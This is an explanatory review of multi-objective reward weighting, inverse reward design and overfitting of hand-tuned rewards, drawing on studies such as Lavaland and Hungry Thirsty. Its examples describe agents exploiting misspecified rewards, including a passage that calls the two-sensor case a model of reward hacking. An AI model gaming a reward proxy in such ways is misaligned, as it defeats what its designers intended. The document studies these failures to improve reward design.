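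This is the basis of a common claim about language models. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and give this as a reason to change the weights during training. They cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues and a later guide, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021).

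Both sources also describe a large exception for policies that can randomise. Picking each extreme half of the time gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beat the balanced option on both criteria. Mixing two policies can give average scores anywhere on the straight line between theirs, so mixtures fill in every dent. Roijers and colleagues conclude that developers need the full Pareto front, dents included, only when they must use deterministic policies and their preferences are not a weighted sum. If policies may randomise, developers need only the policies that some weighted sum would choose, because mixtures of these match or beat every other policy.

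A mixture of this kind picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Most reinforcement learning instead trains a single policy that may randomise at every step, and researchers long believed that the scores such policies can attain formed irregular shapes. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in problems with finitely many states and actions, the set of attainable scores is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every Pareto-optimal policy in these problems is therefore optimal for some set of non-negative weights.

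For a language model that receives one reward per response, the set of attainable average scores is convex because those averages depend linearly on the probabilities of the responses. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the usual training objective as a weighted sum of these averages minus a drift penalty. The model can reach intermediate scores without randomising on each prompt, because it can be brief on some prompts and thorough on others. The claim that fixed weights provably fail therefore needs a further condition, such as a restricted class of policies or criteria that must hold in each response. A real network could meet the first condition if it cannot represent some mixtures of policies. Lu, Wang and colleagues point to the non-convex relation between a model's parameters and its scores, which can make the best policy hard to find, but this alone doesn't make the set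 of attainable scores non-convex.

### Why a reachable trade-off can still be hard to get

Fixed weights often fail to produce a balanced policy even when the attainable set is convex. With the extremes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and all their mixtures, the front is a straight line. Unequal weights select one end of the line, while equal weights make every point on it equally good, so training may stop anywhere. Lu, Herman and Yu show that this is typical of problems with finitely many states and actions, where almost all weights lead to a corner of the front and a tiny change in the weights can move the choice to another corner. A change in the front can also move the choice. Cutting attainable brevity by 10 percent, as in the example above, is equivalent to cutting its weight by 10 percent.

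Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small task that no fixed weights solve reliably. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the task. A fixed weighting gives the agent a reward of 1 per step at the base and a set reward per step in each region. If both region rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one region's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent goes there and never leaves. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so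 the reward does not favour the right one.

The drift penalty softens this behaviour. Because it favours keeping some probability on every response that the reference would give, each set of weights has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the weights and the options. Suppose the reference chooses each of the two extremes half of the time. The formula exp(R/β) from the first section then gives the probability of the brief option before and after its score falls from 1 to 0.9:

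| Drift coefficient β | Best attainable brevity 1 | Best attainable brevity 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 60% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 23% |

A strong drift penalty prevents the flip, but it also keeps the policy close to the reference whatever the weights are. Lu, Herman and Yu found a similar compromise with simulated robots when they added a bonus for randomness in the robot's actions, which has the same smoothing effect. On a one-legged hopping robot, a larger bonus made learning faster and more stable, but the largest they tried lowered final performance. Recipes without a drift penalty lack this source of smoothing.

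### When averages are not what matters

The coin-flipping policy with average scores of (0.5, 0.5) never gives a balanced response, because half of its answers are accurate and long and the other half are brief and wrong. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways to judge such a policy. One applies the user's preferences to the average scores, which makes sense if the user experiences many outcomes and cares about the total. The other applies them to each outcome and then averages the results. Their example for the second is medical treatment, where a patient lives with one result and would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

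Suppose a user values a response only as much as its worse score. The coin-flipper gets 0.5 if we take the worse of its average scores, but 0 if we take the worse score of each response and then average. The balanced option gets 0.45 either way. A weighted sum always gives the same result under both methods, so it cannot express the difference between them.

A simple remedy for language models is to replace the weighted sum with a non-linear formula, such as the lower of the two scores or the conditioned length reward from the previous section. This is simple because the whole response usually gets one reward at the end. It is harder in tasks with rewards at every step, because standard algorithms rely on adding rewards up, and applying a non-linear function to the total is not the same as applying it at each step and adding the results.

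### Fixing a target or a threshold instead

Some methods replace the fixed exchange rate with a fixed goal. Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from a target zₖ for each criterion, usually the best score one could hope for. It measures how far the policy's average score vₖ falls short, multiplies the shortfall by a weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise maxₖ wₖ(zₖ − vₖ)

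With targets of 1 and equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for each of the extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.275 for (0.45, 0.45). Minimising the largest shortfall therefore selects the balanced option, even if the policy is not allowed to randomise.

A constrained method sets a threshold on some criteria and maximises another. To require an average brevity of at least c, training maximises

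accuracy + λ(brevity − c)

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises λ while brevity is below the threshold and lowers it, though never below zero, while brevity is above. The multiplier is therefore a weight that training sets. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) puts both kinds in one reward, with weights that the developer fixes for ordinary objectives and multipliers that training adjusts for constrained ones.

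The next table applies the three rules to the extremes and their mixtures, before and after the best attainable brevity falls from 1 to 0.9. Each pair gives average accuracy, then average brevity.

| Rule | What the developer fixes | Result before | Result after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.48 and 0.52 | Exchange rate | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Tchebycheff, same weights, targets of 1 | Targets and the relative importance of missing them | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.45, 0.49) |
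| Highest accuracy with brevity of at least 0.3 | Threshold | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.67, 0.30) |

Tchebycheff scalarisation and the threshold lose little when the options change because their exchange rates can adjust. For the threshold, the multiplier has to rise from 1 to 1.11. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a related rule, maximising the lowest average score, is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights are found by solving a minimisation problem for each environment. In the example, the equivalent weight on brevity rises from 0.5 to 0.526.

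### How targets fail

A target can become unrealistic. Suppose accuracy cannot exceed 0.3 on hard problems, while the targets are still 1 and the weights are equal. As long as brevity is above 0.3, accuracy has the larger shortfall, so the rule gives up brevity for any gain in accuracy. A target can also become too modest. The version of the formula in the survey by Roijers and colleagues uses the absolute distance from the target, so if a better model scores 0.95 against an old target of 0.8, the extra 0.15 counts as a shortfall.

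Even with a sensible target, looking only at the worst criterion can miss improvements in the others. With targets of 1 and equal weights, (0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.9) tie, although the second is better. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls a policy like the first weakly Pareto optimal, because no alternative improves every criterion at once. Adding a very small multiple of the summed shortfalls breaks such ties. Gradient-based training also works better without the sharp corner where one criterion replaces another as the worst, and *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) smooths this corner.

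### How thresholds fail

The threshold keeps its advantage only while the multiplier can change, because a frozen multiplier is just another fixed weight. If the developer trains on the original options and applies the resulting multiplier of 1 to the new ones, accuracy earns 1 and brevity earns 0.9, so the policy goes to (1, 0) and misses the threshold completely. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out more generally that the right multipliers depend on how the environment responds to actions, which the developer usually doesn't know. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes a new multiplier easier to find by proving that, with a single safety constraint and a drift penalty, the search over all policies becomes a search for one number.

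Another option is a fixed penalty that applies only below the threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses one for safety, where the penalty is a constant times any excess of the average cost over its limit. In the brevity example, a penalty of 5 per point below 0.3 gives the same results as the threshold in the table, before and after the change. The constant only has to exceed the exchange rate between accuracy and brevity, so the same constant works for a wide range of fronts. The method fails when the policy cannot reach the threshold. If brevity cannot exceed 0.25, the same penalty drives the policy to (0, 0.25), which has no accuracy and still misses the threshold. An adjustable multiplier has the same problem, since it keeps rising for as long as the policy misses the threshold.

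Most of these constraints apply to averages. Safe RLHF, a widely used framework for training on human feedback, learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The goal is to keep each output's cost below a limit, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many methods, including Safe RLHF, relax this to a limit on the expected cost. Suppose the limit is 0 and the policy's responses have a cost of −1 on 90 percent of prompts and +9 on the rest, for an average of 0. If the share of high-cost prompts doubles to 20 percent, the average rises above the limit to 1, even though the policy responds to each prompt as before.

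Thresholds and targets are also more sensitive than weighted sums to a judge scoring everything too high or too low. If a judge overrates the brevity of every response to a new kind of prompt by 0.1, a weighted sum still ranks the responses to each prompt the same way, but a floor of 0.3 now admits responses that should have scored 0.2. Reward models trained only on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so a threshold on their scores means little unless other labels establish which scores are acceptable.

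Finally, the multiplier may never settle. In the task with the base and two regions, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that the agent kept switching between staying in a region and leaving it as the multipliers rose and fell. Its behaviour satisfied the constraints over time, but the policy at any single moment did not, so stopping training and deploying the latest policy would fail. They instead train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent runs. In a larger simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met every requirement. A drift penalty reduces the switching for the same reason it prevents flips with fixed weights.

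### Do the alternatives help language models?

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining objectives by training small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak under each of three methods, a weighted sum, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and Lagrange multipliers. Tchebycheff scalarisation and Lagrange multipliers finished at about 0.44, while the weighted sum averaged 0.36 over three runs. However, the two higher-scoring methods produced responses three to four times as long as those from another method that reached 0.42. Whether this different trade-off is better depends on how much the developer values short answers.

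The same training procedure gave a clearer result on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Under the weighted sum, accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak as responses shrank to about 210 tokens, while Tchebycheff scalarisation and Lagrange multipliers improved all three objectives. The geometry of the front may explain part of the difference between the two base models, but Lu and Jiang's results don't isolate its effect, because training can also stall before it reaches the best policy for a given rule. They also trained and tested each model on problems from the same dataset. Their results show that the choice of rule matters, but the argument that targets and thresholds work better when the options change still depends mainly on the geometry.

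## Why can weights that work in the training environment be wrong in a new one?

In the example of the accurate and the brief option, the brief one scored higher under weights of 0.48 on accuracy and 0.52 on brevity until the best attainable brevity fell from 1 to 0.9. Under weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it would have scored higher both before and after the change. A developer who saw only the original options had no reason to prefer either pair, because any weight on brevity above 0.5 gave identical behaviour. The weights were underdetermined, meaning that many weightings fitted everything the developer had checked.

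Write φ(a) for the list of a behaviour's scores, usually called features, and w for the list of weights, so that the reward is the weighted sum w·φ(a). Behaviour a is best in an environment if

w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) ≥ 0 for every available alternative b

Each alternative available in the training environment rules out some weights, but usually a region of possible weights remains. A new environment offers other alternatives, and the remaining weights may rank those differently from one another. More training in the original environment doesn't help, because it adds no alternatives.

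### Lava and the two sensors

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects the terrain to be dirt and grass and wants the robot to stay off the grass where possible. She doesn't think of lava, and the training map has none.

Suppose the reward weights are −1 for each dirt cell and −2 for each grass cell, and the robot can cross either 6 dirt cells or 4 grass cells. The totals are −6 and −8, so the robot takes the dirt route, as Alice intended. Neither route contains lava, so the weight on lava, L, could have any value without changing the robot's choice.

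On a new map, the robot can cross either 6 dirt cells, earning −6, or 2 dirt cells and 2 lava cells, earning −2 + 2L. Alice left lava out of her reward, which amounts to setting L to 0. This gives lava a higher reward than dirt, so the robot takes the second route. Any L below −2 would have kept it on the dirt. Similarly, if all the responses a developer compared were equally safe, those comparisons don't constrain the assistant's safety weight.

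In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' other case, a robot has two sensors that always agree in training because both identify every type of terrain correctly. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 when the first and second sensors report a target and 0 otherwise, and let the reward for a cell be a·s₁ + b·s₂. Only the sum a + b affects behaviour in training, so weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equivalent. In the test, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as a target, so the three weightings give lava rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. This is a simple model of reward hacking. The judge in the first section made a similar mistake when it credited bulleted lists for what sympathy had achieved.

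### How can a robot infer what the designer meant?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the weights Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that her proxy reward leads to behaviour she considers good in the training environment. Inverse reward design then works in four steps.

1. Work out how the robot would behave in the training environment under the proxy weights w̃, and average the features of that behaviour. Call the result φ̃. If Alice's true weights are w, this behaviour is worth w·φ̃ to her.
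2. Assume that she chooses proxies with probability P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃). Here β measures her skill at choosing rewards (it is not the drift coefficient of earlier sections). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best proxy.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to get the posterior, P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w). P(w) is the prior probability of the true weights, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the proxies Alice could have written.
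4. Draw a sample of weights from the posterior. In the new environment, choose the behaviour with the highest reward under whichever sampled weights are worst for it.

Suppose the true grass weight is either −2 or −1, L is either −10 or +10, and all four combinations are equally likely. Alice can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass, and β is 1. She picks the dirt proxy. If the grass weight is −2, the dirt route is better by 2, and she would pick it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88 percent. If the grass weight is −1, the grass route is better by 2, and the probability is 12 percent. The probability that the grass weight is −2 therefore rises from 50 to 88 percent. The calculation doesn't involve L, so −10 and +10 remain equally likely.

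On the new map, averaging over this uncertainty would not protect the robot. Because the reward is linear, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, and the average of −10 and +10 is 0, the original mistaken weight. The worst case is −22 for the lava route and −6 for the dirt route, so the cautious rule in step 4 keeps the robot on the dirt.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because shifting every option's features by the same amount can change which option has the best worst case, though it never changes which is best on average. Of the three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features of the training behaviour worked best. They also got more robust results by taking the worst case separately at each step. The planner then avoids lava if any one sampled set of weights gives lava a low reward. When whole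 paths are judged instead, a single set must give a low reward to every kind of dangerous cell at once.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps, which they called Lavaland. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

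In the simpler tests, the robot was given an indicator for each type of terrain, and the proxy weights were random. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy weights literally, both when lava was new and when the sensors began to disagree.

The harder tests had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended values were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version fitted a linear reward to these values using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, and its results were much like those of the simpler tests. The other version first classified each cell as one of the known terrains and then applied the values. All methods did much worse in this version. The classifier had to label lava as one of the known terrains, and if it labelled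 even one lava cell as a target, a robot that took its reward literally might head for that cell. Classification also removed much of the evidence that the cell was unusual before any inference could use it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the lava rates but don't give exact numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The experiments still support the central idea that a robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot if it knows which weights the training environment did not determine.

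### What can training data settle about a reward?

The lava weight would remain unknown however long Alice watched her robot on the training map. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. They call this ambiguity partial identifiability.

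| Data from one environment | What remains open about the reward |
| --- | --- |
| The best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Rewards for steps that no run can reach, and changes that add the same constant to every run's total |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of any parts of runs | Rewards for impossible steps, the overall scale and, in some environments, much more |

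Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If a rater's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, how often the rater prefers a to b shows how far apart they are in reward, whereas a rater who never errs reveals only their order. This advantage depends on real raters making mistakes as the formula assumes, and on having enough repeated comparisons to measure the frequencies.

Ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same behaviour in the environment where the designer will use it, so most of these data are good enough for finding the best policy in the training environment. In a new environment, the remaining rewards can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of +10 for A and −10 for B, so the designer cannot use demonstrations to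 distinguish them. If A becomes 90 percent likely, the first reward still averages 0, but the second now averages 8.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any data, including demonstrations, that depend on the reward only through the long-run value of each action. Wherever the effects of actions have changed, a reward that fits such data perfectly could assign those actions any average value. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action, so it does not apply directly to rewards that depend only on the situation and the action. It also does not cover noisy comparisons of parts of runs, which leave little ambiguity about the reward.

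### Which extra evidence narrows the weights?

Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. In the sensor example, a single map on which the sensors give different readings would separate a from b. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose such environments when an expert's demonstrations are hard to obtain. For linear rewards, they show that each environment reveals the weights only in certain directions. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then collects demonstrations wherever they would add the most information about weights that matter but are still uncertain.

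They tested this with simulated experts in random environments of 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, they measured how far the resulting policies fell short of the best possible value in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100.

| Source of demonstrations | Ten equally different environments | Ten unevenly different environments |
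| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| All ten in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Active choice after a period of rotation | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, almost all of the improvement came from using more than one environment. Which ones were chosen mattered more when some were nearly redundant. In a separate test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match rotation's results with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal, where an expert who wanders evenly shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same.

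Villin and colleagues also prove that if a new environment depends on a direction that none of the training environments reveal, more demonstrations cannot remove the resulting error. For example, ten maps without lava are no better than one for finding the weight on lava.

A designer's opinion of suboptimal behaviour is also evidence about what the weights should be. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Alice would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. She starts with a penalty on price alone, sees the agent pick a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. The agent now picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she thinks she has finished. She has not penalised overnight flights because the agent has never wrongly chosen one, and on the next trip it books a cheap overnight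 flight. Tuning by trial and error can easily leave such gaps, and rewards that experts tuned by hand have also failed in harder layouts of the same task.

Inverse reward design alone can't fill this gap, because Alice's final reward shows only that the $7 flight is best. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so the agent learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. The algorithm chooses each question to maximise the expected information about the true reward.

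Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight choices with 20 features and on a navigation task with 20 objects. After as few as five questions, even randomly selected questions with only a few options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Active selection improved the results further and often recovered the true reward completely. The test favoured the method, because the answers came from a simulated designer who followed the formula that the algorithm assumed. The method still can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so it helps with overnight flights, which were among the training options, but not with lava.

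### GIFT and the use of stated intent

If the training environment contains no evidence about a new object, information about it has to come from elsewhere. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge. For example, if a person shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the robot may learn a reward for packing paintbrushes, although the person meant art supplies in general.

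GIFT keeps this reward unchanged and translates the new scene instead. GPT-4o compares movements the person preferred with the robot's default movements and writes down the goal that best explains the difference, such as packing art supplies. When unfamiliar objects appear, it matches each one to a training object that has the same role under this goal, or labels it a distractor. For example, it matches modelling clay to a paintbrush and labels a toothbrush a distractor. The linear reward then scores the translated scene with its original weights.

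Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects in training and testing. They measured how often the reward correctly predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with the same language model but no inferred goal. GIFT beat the best of these by 20 percent on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7 percent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. On a physical robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured modelling clay when the goal was to pack art supplies and a phone when the goal was to store valuables.

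The comparison without an inferred goal is the most informative, because it shows that the language model's common sense was not enough by itself. Whether two objects belong together depends on the goal. A paintbrush belongs with modelling clay if the goal is to group art supplies, but not if it is to group painting supplies.

Amin and colleagues also prove that translation causes little error when the matched objects are very similar for the purpose at hand. The proof uses a graded measure of similarity, but the experiments used yes-or-no matches, so it is only a rough guide to their results. The system had no way to abstain when unsure. It also worked from written labels of the objects, which a real robot would have to produce from its camera images.

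The distractor label is a particular safety concern because a new hazard unrelated to the inferred goal could be labelled a distractor, and the robot might then ignore it. Inverse reward design tends towards the opposite mistake of avoiding anything new.

### Is it right to avoid whatever is unknown?

If L is really +10 in the lava example, the cautious robot earns −6 when it could have earned 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest using the posterior to decide when to ask the designer a question. That would work well if the robot could stop safely and someone were available to answer.

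Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a different rule, which is to choose the behaviour whose largest possible loss is smallest. For planning, they define loss as regret, the gap between the reward the robot gets and the most it could have got. In the example, the dirt route has a regret of 24 if L is +10, and the lava route has a regret of 16 if L is −10. A robot that has to commit to one route would therefore cross the lava. If L could be no higher than +2, the largest regret of the dirt route would fall to 8 and the robot would avoid the lava. This rule reduces needless caution, but the decision depends heavily on how good the designer thinks an unknown thing could be.

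Lazzati and Metelli's calculation also gives the largest loss that remains after the best choice. If this loss is too high, the data are not informative enough for the task, and the designer should collect more or accept a weaker guarantee. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data, without showing whether the data are informative enough.

### How much depends on the prior and the features?

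If the training environment gives no information about a weight, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Alice's robot was cautious because its prior included −10 as a possible value of L. If it had started with the belief that L lies between −1 and 0, its worst case for the lava route would have been −4, and it would have crossed. Lazzati and Metelli avoid prior probabilities by considering every reward that fits the data, but someone still has to decide which rewards are possible, and the regret example shows how much that decision can matter.

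The choice of features raises a similar difficulty, because no set of weights can express a distinction that the features leave out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue values, where probably no linear reward would come close to the true one. Mindermann and colleagues found that this kind of error can be hard to notice. When the true reward included interactions between features but the algorithm used a simple weighted sum, it assigned high probability to its answer and still led to poor choices in new environments. Allowing for interactions fixed the problem, and the designer could still answer questions about simple weighted sums.

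*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) addresses the choice of features more directly. Its process starts from a description of the task, derives measurable outcomes from the task's objectives and selects some of these to reward. It then keeps the whole region of weights that agree with the designer's stated preferences, and the designer answers further questions until the region is small enough. This shows how uncertain the weights are, but an objective that nobody thought of would still be missing.

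### Can the inference scale to large models?

Inverse reward design takes a lot of computation because Z(w) covers every proxy the designer could have written, and each one requires working out how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other treats Alice's proxy as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour and applies standard methods for learning from demonstrations. Mindermann and colleagues reduced the computation further by asking only about a pool of 100 proxies whose behaviour they had computed in advance. They could then compare a million candidate true rewards without any new planning.

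Finding out how a language model would behave under another weighting can require another full training run. Inferring a reward from the model's behaviour is also difficult, because the standard calculation sums over all possible responses. *IR³* (2026) compares responses from the model before and after training, so that this intractable sum cancels out. It aims to find a reward that explains how training changed the model. However, it notes that other rewards could explain the same change, so the easier calculation still doesn't identify a unique reward.

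Developers can look for underdetermined weights without computing a posterior. If they have saved the criterion scores of several responses to each prompt, they can find many weightings that pick the same responses on the training prompts, then apply all of them to new prompts. Prompts where the weightings pick different responses are good ones to show to a person. This check takes almost no compute, but it only compares existing responses, and a policy trained on one of those weightings may produce new ones.

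## Do hand-tuned weights overfit the conditions they were tuned in?

In the flight-booking example, Alice changed her penalties until the agent chose the flight she wanted. Most developers of reinforcement learning systems tune their rewards the same way. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the weights and repeat. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had designed their published driving rewards. The researchers behind eight papers described the process, and all of them had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with the trained policy.

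The result of each round of tuning depends on the algorithm, its settings and the length of training as well as on the reward, so the chosen weights may suit one learning context and fail in another. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial policies, in which case even the designer's final run happens under different conditions from the tuning. When other researchers reuse the reward to compare algorithms, the comparison favours the algorithm the reward was tuned with.

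A policy's skill during tuning can affect which collision penalty a developer chooses. With a large penalty, a policy that still drives badly may learn not to move. A developer who lowers the penalty until the car starts driving may end up with a weight that is too lenient for a competent driver. Many published penalties were lenient. Of nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could check, seven gave a higher total to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to a car that stayed parked. This happens easily when progress earns reward at every step. At 1 point per 10 metres and −20 for a collision, a car that crashes after 500 metres earns 30, and a parked car earns 0. The review doesn't establish that tuning caused the low penalties, but it shows that a reward can still have an obvious fault after tuning.

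### When has a reward overfitted?

Booth and colleagues adapt the definition of overfitting from ordinary machine learning. Let M(r, D) be the average true performance of policies trained with reward r in a set of learning contexts D. A reward r₁ has overfitted to a smaller set of contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

So r₁ does better where the designer tuned it and worse over the wider range. Measuring this requires a true performance score separate from the reward.

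Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, has such a score. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. True performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The reward assigns a weight to each of four yes-or-no features, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so exactly one feature applies at any time.

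The team chose each number in a reward from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, leaving 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents with each reward in each context, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the long-run value of every action. They ranked the rewards by true performance and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

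| Contexts compared | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

A tau of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on 56 percent of pairs, ignoring ties, compared with 50 percent by chance. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained with this reward were not hungry for an average of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 of 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps when it was 0.8.

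The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. A reward ten steps away keeps 90 percent of its value at 0.99, 11 percent at 0.8 and 0.1 percent at 0.5. An agent with a factor of 0.5 gives almost no weight to a distant meal, so it unsurprisingly needs different rewards. The learning rate sets only the size of each update, not the goal, so the tau of 0.11 in the last row is more surprising.

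The rankings probably look less stable than rankings of the final policies would, for two reasons. Performance was added up over the whole of training, so a reward scored worse if the agent learned the right behaviour from it slowly. Each score was also an average of only ten runs, and random variation between runs lowers any correlation. The repeated runs confirm that large reversals happen, but they don't show how much of the general disagreement is noise.

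Changing the algorithm also changed the rankings. Booth and colleagues tested 107 expert-written rewards with Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (DDQN, PPO and A2C). Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms. Out of a million steps, one reward led to about 232,000 without hunger under DDQN and 107 under A2C. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for the rest.

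### How experts went wrong on the same task

The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, spent an hour on Hungry Thirsty. They chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, used them to train agents, and submitted their best combination. The positions of the food and water changed each time they trained a new agent, and their instructions were to find a reward that worked in every layout.

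Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward by planning, so that a learning algorithm would not influence the results. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of these problems, and 1 for having neither. It worked in the easy layout but failed in the hardest. By a rough calculation, it failed because the agent earns more by standing at the water, hungry, for the whole episode when the food is far away. After drinking, the agent has ten steps on average before it is thirsty again. Suppose it walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and then goes back to drink, turning round early if it becomes thirsty on the way. If the food is 3 steps away, it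 spends on average 2.7 steps of each cycle walking there, 7.3 eating and 3.7 thirsty, and it earns about 0.62 per step, compared with about 0.45 for staying at the water and drinking. If the food is 9 steps away, the averages are 6.1, 3.9 and 7.1 steps, and it earns only 0.38 per step.

A reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty fails because the agent can collect it indefinitely, even though the number looks reasonable as a description of how good that state is. This kind of error was the main cause of faulty rewards in the study. Of the experts, 83 percent described ranking the states from best to worst and assigning numbers accordingly, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. The participant in the example was among the 30 percent, and had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake.

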